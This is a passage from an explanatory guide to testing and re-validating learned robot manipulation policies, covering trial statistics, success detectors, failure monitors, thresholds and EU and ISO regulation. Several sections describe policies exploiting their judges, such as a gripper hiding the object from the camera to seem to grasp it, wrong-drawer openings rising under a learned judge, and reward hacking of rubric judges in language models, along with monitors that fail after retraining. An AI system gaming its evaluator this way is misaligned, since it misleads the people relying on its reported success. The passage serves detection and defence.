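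If the engineer tests five starting positions 12 times each, and the policy does nearly the same thing in every repeat, the 60 trials provide little more information than five. Five successes with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, while 60 independent successes would lower that limit to 4.9%. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a robot practicing picking up and placing objects succeeded in 78.7% of attempts under one of two practice rules, with a confidence interval from 65.1% to 88.0%. The paper notes that this interval is too optimistic because it treats the attempts as independent, although they came from only three sessions.

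**Stopping when the results look good.** Suppose one of the 59 planned attempts fails, and the engineer decides to continue to 93, the number that allows for one failure. An arm with a 5% failure rate would pass this combined test 7.5% of the time, whereas the original plan kept that chance below 5%. Restarting the count after each failure is worse. If the engineer restarts after each of ten supposed fixes that change nothing, the same arm has a 39% chance of completing 59 attempts without a failure at least once. The report should list every series of trials, including those that ended in a failure. Stopping early because the arm has already failed too often can't lead to a false claim of safety.

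**Changed conditions.** A policy that succeeds in trials may fail when the light changes at sunset or somebody moves the camera. In trials by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting positions. After the lab was reorganized, it failed all eight attempts from the same positions. If the reorganization had made no difference, a drop this large would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The robot itself can also change. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory robot whose grip on a vial cap slips once its fingers have warmed up, a failure that a ten-minute test would miss.

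The trials also have to include the hazard being tested. If a foam hand reached toward the shelf in only 12 of the 59 attempts, only those 12 provide evidence about hands, and the upper limit on the failure rate with a hand present is 22%.

An operator who straightens a tilted mug or nudges the glass back before the final image turns a failure into a recorded success. If this hides the only three failures in 60 attempts, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 12% instead of 4.9%. Most operators do this out of habit, not to deceive anyone. Gao and colleagues recommend recording every retry and intervention, because a 90% success rate with retries is not the same as 90% on the first attempt. Filming the whole session makes interventions easy to find later. If a success detector judges the attempts instead of a person, the failure count also needs the correction for an imperfect judge.

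## Repeating the checks after the robot has learned more

Suppose the mug arm passes its trials and then practices overnight. Its success detector accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes the accepted motions more likely. In the evening the detector accepted 53 of 100 attempts, and in the morning it accepts 83. The new policy may be much better at placing mugs, or it may leave more of them in positions that the detector wrongly accepts.

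The trial results, the detector's error rates and the monitor's threshold were all obtained with the old policy. Any of them could be wrong for the new one, even though the detector and the monitor have not changed.

### How a policy comes to exploit its judge

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example in which the judge was a person, who repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A model learned to predict these choices, and the robot trained to score well on the model. In a grasping task, the robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

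Nobody programmed this trick; training reinforces behavior that scores well, and blocking the view is easier than grasping. The kitchen arm could similarly learn to stop with its gripper in front of the mug, hiding the gap between the mug and the shelf.

More recent experiments use vision-language models as judges. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a nut-assembly task using only such a model's verdicts earned increasing reward but never completed the task. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested 40 tasks, most of them simulated. The policies began with random motions and learned only from a judge's estimates of their progress. With GPT-5 as the judge, they reached a success rate of at least 50% on only seven tasks. In most failures under the general-purpose judges, the judge estimated high progress when the robot had made little. The judges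 missed brief events, misread partly hidden objects and gave credit when an object was merely close to its goal.

The researchers' own judge, SOLE-R1, reached the same success rate on 24 tasks. When it failed, its scores were usually too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. A version trained only on good demonstrations was much easier to exploit, so a judge's training data probably needs to include failures. Schroeder and colleagues were testing their own model against others, and newer general models may be harder to exploit.

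### When success and failure rise together

Those policies are easy to catch because anyone watching can see that they don't do the task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious case. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer, and a learned judge called Robometer scored each attempt from eight images. Training on these scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. But the share of attempts in which the arm failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the policy trained instead on the simulator's record of the middle drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

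The researchers then tested the policies on a real arm, with 120 attempts per row:

| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The wrong-drawer failure rates of the two trained policies differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. This is good evidence that the judge caused the increase, though its exact size is uncertain. The success rate improved, so an engineer who looked only at that would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

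Robometer's accuracy would not have given a warning either. In simulation, its ROC-AUC for separating successes from all failures was 0.850. For separating successes from wrong-drawer failures it was only 0.539, close to guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average:

overall AUC = λ × AUC for wrong-drawer failures + (1 − λ) × AUC for other failures

Here λ is the share of failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer, about 17%. The weighted average is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. It stays high despite the low value for the difficult wrong-drawer failures because the easy failures are much more common.

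Theory explains why both outcomes became more common. This kind of training usually penalizes the policy for moving far from the original one. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the original probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the judge's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. This makes higher-scoring attempts more likely relative to lower-scoring ones. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for the other failures.

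Suppose β is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score of its group. The multipliers are then 3.6 for successes, 3.4 for wrong-drawer failures and 1.4 for other failures. After rescaling, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common even if the judge scores successes higher, as long as it scores the wrong drawer above the average attempt.

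An engineer can check for this before any training. The current policy makes between 120 and 512 attempts, somebody labels each one, and the engineer compares the judge's average scores. If wrong-object failures score above the average of all attempts, training will probably make them more common. If one outcome directly replaces another, the engineer compares those two outcomes instead. In a stacking task, for example, the policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube took the place of stacking the right one. In one arrangement, wrong stacks scored higher than right ones, and training raised their share from 20% to 69%. In two others, the check predicted no increase, and the wrong stacks disappeared.

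The prediction was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. This strongly supports the method on the two tasks they studied. But the engineer has to think of a failure before anyone can label it. For the mug, the list of failures should include at least the wrong mug, the wrong shelf and the gripper blocking the view.

The researchers also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer earns no credit. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts on the real arm and succeeded in 18.3%. The fix requires training in simulation, because a program cannot reset the objects in a real kitchen and render the images again.

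### Judges that play no part in training

Wan and colleagues recommend scoring the old and new policies twice, once with the judge used in training and once with judges that the policy never trained on. They then calculate:

gain ratio = gain according to the held-out judges / gain according to the training judge

In the kitchen example, the detector reports a gain of 30 points, from 53% to 83%. Suppose people who watch the same attempts, 100 for each policy, count 50 successes for the old policy and 62 for the new one, a gain of 12 points. The ratio is 12/30 = 0.4, so the held-out judges confirm 40% of the reported gain. A ratio of 1 would mean they confirmed all of it, and a negative ratio would mean the policy got worse while the detector reported progress. The engineer should report both gains alongside the ratio, because the ratio is unstable when the reported gain is small. With a reported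 gain of 2 points, one changed verdict in 100 attempts moves the ratio by 0.5.

The hand labels also show which of the detector's errors changed:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 48 of 50 | 60 of 62 |
| Failures accepted | 5 of 50 | 23 of 38 |

The detector still recognizes almost every success, but its false acceptance rate has risen from 10% to 61%. If the engineer corrected the new success rate with the old error rates, the estimate would be 85% instead of 62%. Every version of the policy therefore needs its own hand-labeled sample, with a separate count of false acceptances.

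If time is short, people can review only the attempts the detector accepted. In this example, they would reject 5 of 53 for the old policy and 23 of 83 for the new one. This would show the rise in false acceptances, but not any change in false rejections.

Wan and colleagues had found no measurement of how reliable a learned robot judge remains when a policy trains against it. The drawer and stacking experiments now provide one, but the most detailed evidence of a judge's errors growing during training comes only from language models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions while a judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they examined the criteria that the judge had just begun to count as met. With a weak judge, the share of these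 that three held-out models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

A better judge therefore reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. These percentages do not apply to robots, which have different tasks and different ways to fool a judge.

Held-out judges can also share the training judge's mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on language models, describes a study in which the reference judge also overrated the policy's answers. The same could happen with a robot. In the drawer experiment, a second judge, RoboReward-8B, gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.95, the same as successes. An engineer who had used it to check the policy trained on Robometer would probably have accepted much of the false progress as real.

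A held-out judge for the mug should therefore use different evidence, such as a camera at shelf height, the wrist force sensor or a person standing at the shelf. The engineer also has to keep this judge out of development, because if they try fifty versions and always keep the one it scores highest, it gradually becomes part of the training.

Even a fairly high ratio can hide a serious problem. In the simulated drawer task, Robometer's average estimate of success rose by 13.7 points and true success by 10.2, which gives a ratio of 0.74. But wrong-drawer failures rose by more than successes did. The engineer needs to count each type of failure as well as the total.

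### Monitors and thresholds that go out of date

A new policy can also make a check unreliable, even if it was never trained against that check, because its attempts no longer come from the same pool as those used to set the conformal threshold. Wan and colleagues point out that selecting attempts by the judge's own scores changes the pool too. An engineer who calibrates on all attempts but applies the threshold only to accepted ones can no longer rely on the stated error rate.

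Monitors that use a policy's internal activations depend most on the policy's version. *Tri-Info* (2026) tested monitors after replacing π0 with π0.5 on the same simulated tasks. Three earlier monitors, including SAFE and FIPER, fell to a balanced accuracy of 0.50 because they had learned patterns specific to π0's activations. The paper's new monitor still reached 0.90. It instead measures properties such as how varied the commands are and how well one command predicts the next.

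A smaller change to the policy can harm the monitor less. In another test, the researchers trained π0.5 once on expert demonstrations and once on a mixture that included clumsy ones. On the second policy, their monitor scored 0.716 when trained only on the first policy's attempts and 0.728 when trained on the second policy's own. Retraining a policy therefore doesn't always ruin the monitor, but the engineer has to measure whether it has.

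Results from real arms are less encouraging. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) used 434 recorded attempts by four VLAs on SO-101 arms. The monitor's ROC-AUC fell from 0.62 on the original task to 0.536 after a switch to another task or policy version. Each switch changed both the task and the network's weights, so the results do not show how much of the drop came from retraining alone. Changing the monitor's threshold cannot reverse the drop, because ROC-AUC does not depend on it.

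Jadhav and colleagues instead refit the monitor's last layer after every attempt, using only whether the attempt succeeded. After a switch, this raised the ROC-AUC to 0.656, compared with 0.613 for a full reset at the moment of the switch. The improvement is clear, but the monitor is still too weak to rely on alone.

They also adjust the alarm threshold τ after each successful attempt:

τ_new = τ_old + η × (false alarm − α)

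"False alarm" is 1 if the alarm went off and 0 if it did not, α is the target rate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one success in ten sets off the alarm. After 1,000 successes, the overall false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be within about 2 percentage points of the target, even if conditions changed. The rule does not limit how many failures the alarm misses.

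It also assumes that the robot always finds out the true outcome. If the kitchen arm's success detector supplies the outcomes and counts more and more failures as successes, the monitor will learn to treat those failures as normal. People should therefore label at least some of the attempts the monitor learns from.

Adding a safety margin can sometimes carry a guarantee over to the next policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers people who react to a machine, such as a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but waits for a fast one. Changing the car's policy changes the pedestrian's behavior, so the old data no longer describe it. The method recalibrates after every round and widens the margin by the largest change in people's movements that the next policy update could cause.

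Suppose the kitchen program predicted the position of a person's hand to within 10 cm in 95% of attempts. If each 0.1 m/s change in the arm's commanded speed can shift the hand's path by at most 3 cm, and the new policy's commands differ from the old policy's by up to 0.2 m/s, the margin must grow from 10 cm to 16 cm. The engineer can recalculate the margin once the new policy has produced its own data. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same idea to controllers with barrier functions.

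The hard part is finding a reliable limit on how strongly people react. Retraining can also change a neural network's commands so much that the wider margin leaves the arm no room to work. The method needs a lot of data as well, because its guarantee is meant to hold for the particular calibration set and not only on average. For N attempts, it replaces the tolerated error rate α with

α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

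where δ is the accepted chance that the calibration set is misleading. This number must be positive. With α and δ both at 5%, that takes at least 600 attempts with each policy, compared with 19 for the simpler rule.

### Which changes reopen which checks

Checks may need repeating when a robot's hardware or surroundings change, as well as after retraining. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* recommends adaptive or refitted thresholds for long-term use, because hardware wears and sensors drift. *SAFECAST* (2026) lists clutter, lighting, new objects, different starting positions and reworded instructions as changes that can make a policy fail. Its monitor was more reliable under such changes when the training and calibration data included examples with changed images and instructions. An engineer can prepare for a new lamp this way, but a change missing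 from the examples still needs a new test.

For the mug arm, the rechecks might look like this:

| Change | Checks to repeat | What can usually stay |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Success detector's errors, failure monitor and its threshold, hardware trials, any correction of simulated results | The written limits and the proof behind the reachable-set check |
| Camera moved or replaced | Position error and delay, all distance margins that use them, success detector, monitor, policy's success rate | Joint limits and braking tests |
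| Gripper replaced or worn | Shape and weight in the collision model, braking, grip and release tests, contact forces, monitor, hardware trials | Camera calibration, if the camera is not on the gripper |
| New objects | Sizes and weights, success tolerances, spill prediction, detector, monitor, trials with those objects | Separation from people, if the load stays within the assumed range |
| Room or lighting | Keep-out volumes, places where the arm could clamp someone, camera errors, detector, monitor, policy's success rate | Joint limits and braking tests |
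| Success detector | False acceptances and false rejections, threshold for "unsure", corrected success rates, any policy trained on its verdicts | Safety checks that do not use its output |

A retrained policy can move the arm faster than the speed used in the braking tests. The engineer should either prevent this with a fixed speed limit outside the policy or repeat the tests at the higher speed.

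The engineer can rerun a success predicate on saved recordings in minutes, but new hardware trials need the arm, and a series of 59 takes about two hours. A policy that changes every night would need a new series every morning, so it makes more sense to combine several nights of practice into one update. The arm can keep using the last tested version in the meantime, and return to it if the new one fails.

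A camera mount can bend slightly or a finger pad can wear down without anyone noticing. The engineer can look for such changes by repeating a fixed set of attempts every month and comparing the sensor readings as well as the success rate.

### What outside approval covers

Outside assessors usually concentrate on a robot's safety functions, such as a protective stop that works independently of the learned policy. They can test such a function because it has a defined trigger and a required response. If it stops the arm in time whatever the policy commands, the manufacturer can retrain the policy without changing the part they examined. Their approval is then evidence that the arm will stop for a person, but not that it will put the mug in the right place or leave the glass intact. The manufacturer still has to reassess the whole application if the new policy does a more dangerous job.

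The main standard for industrial arms, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, does not cover the kitchen arm. According to a proposal available from MTA, a British manufacturing association, ISO 10218 also does not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that actively keep themselves upright. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that balance, whether they move on legs, on wheels or by other means. ISO listed it as a committee draft in June 2026, so its requirements could still change.

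ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers functional safety in systems that use AI. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing, and has less standing than a full international standard.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly briefing. Under the text adopted in 2023, an independent body must assess safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning before a manufacturer can sell them. This requirement covers learned systems that perform a safety function, so it would not normally apply to a policy for handling a mug if the robot has an independent stop. It could apply to a monitor that keeps learning after the sale, if people's safety depended on it.

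The EU amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organization, says the amendment moves machinery to a different section of the EU's AI Act so that machinery law can set the technical requirements for AI in machines. Article 3 requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, 2026). A manufacturer of a learned safety component therefore has to follow those additions as well as the 2023 text.
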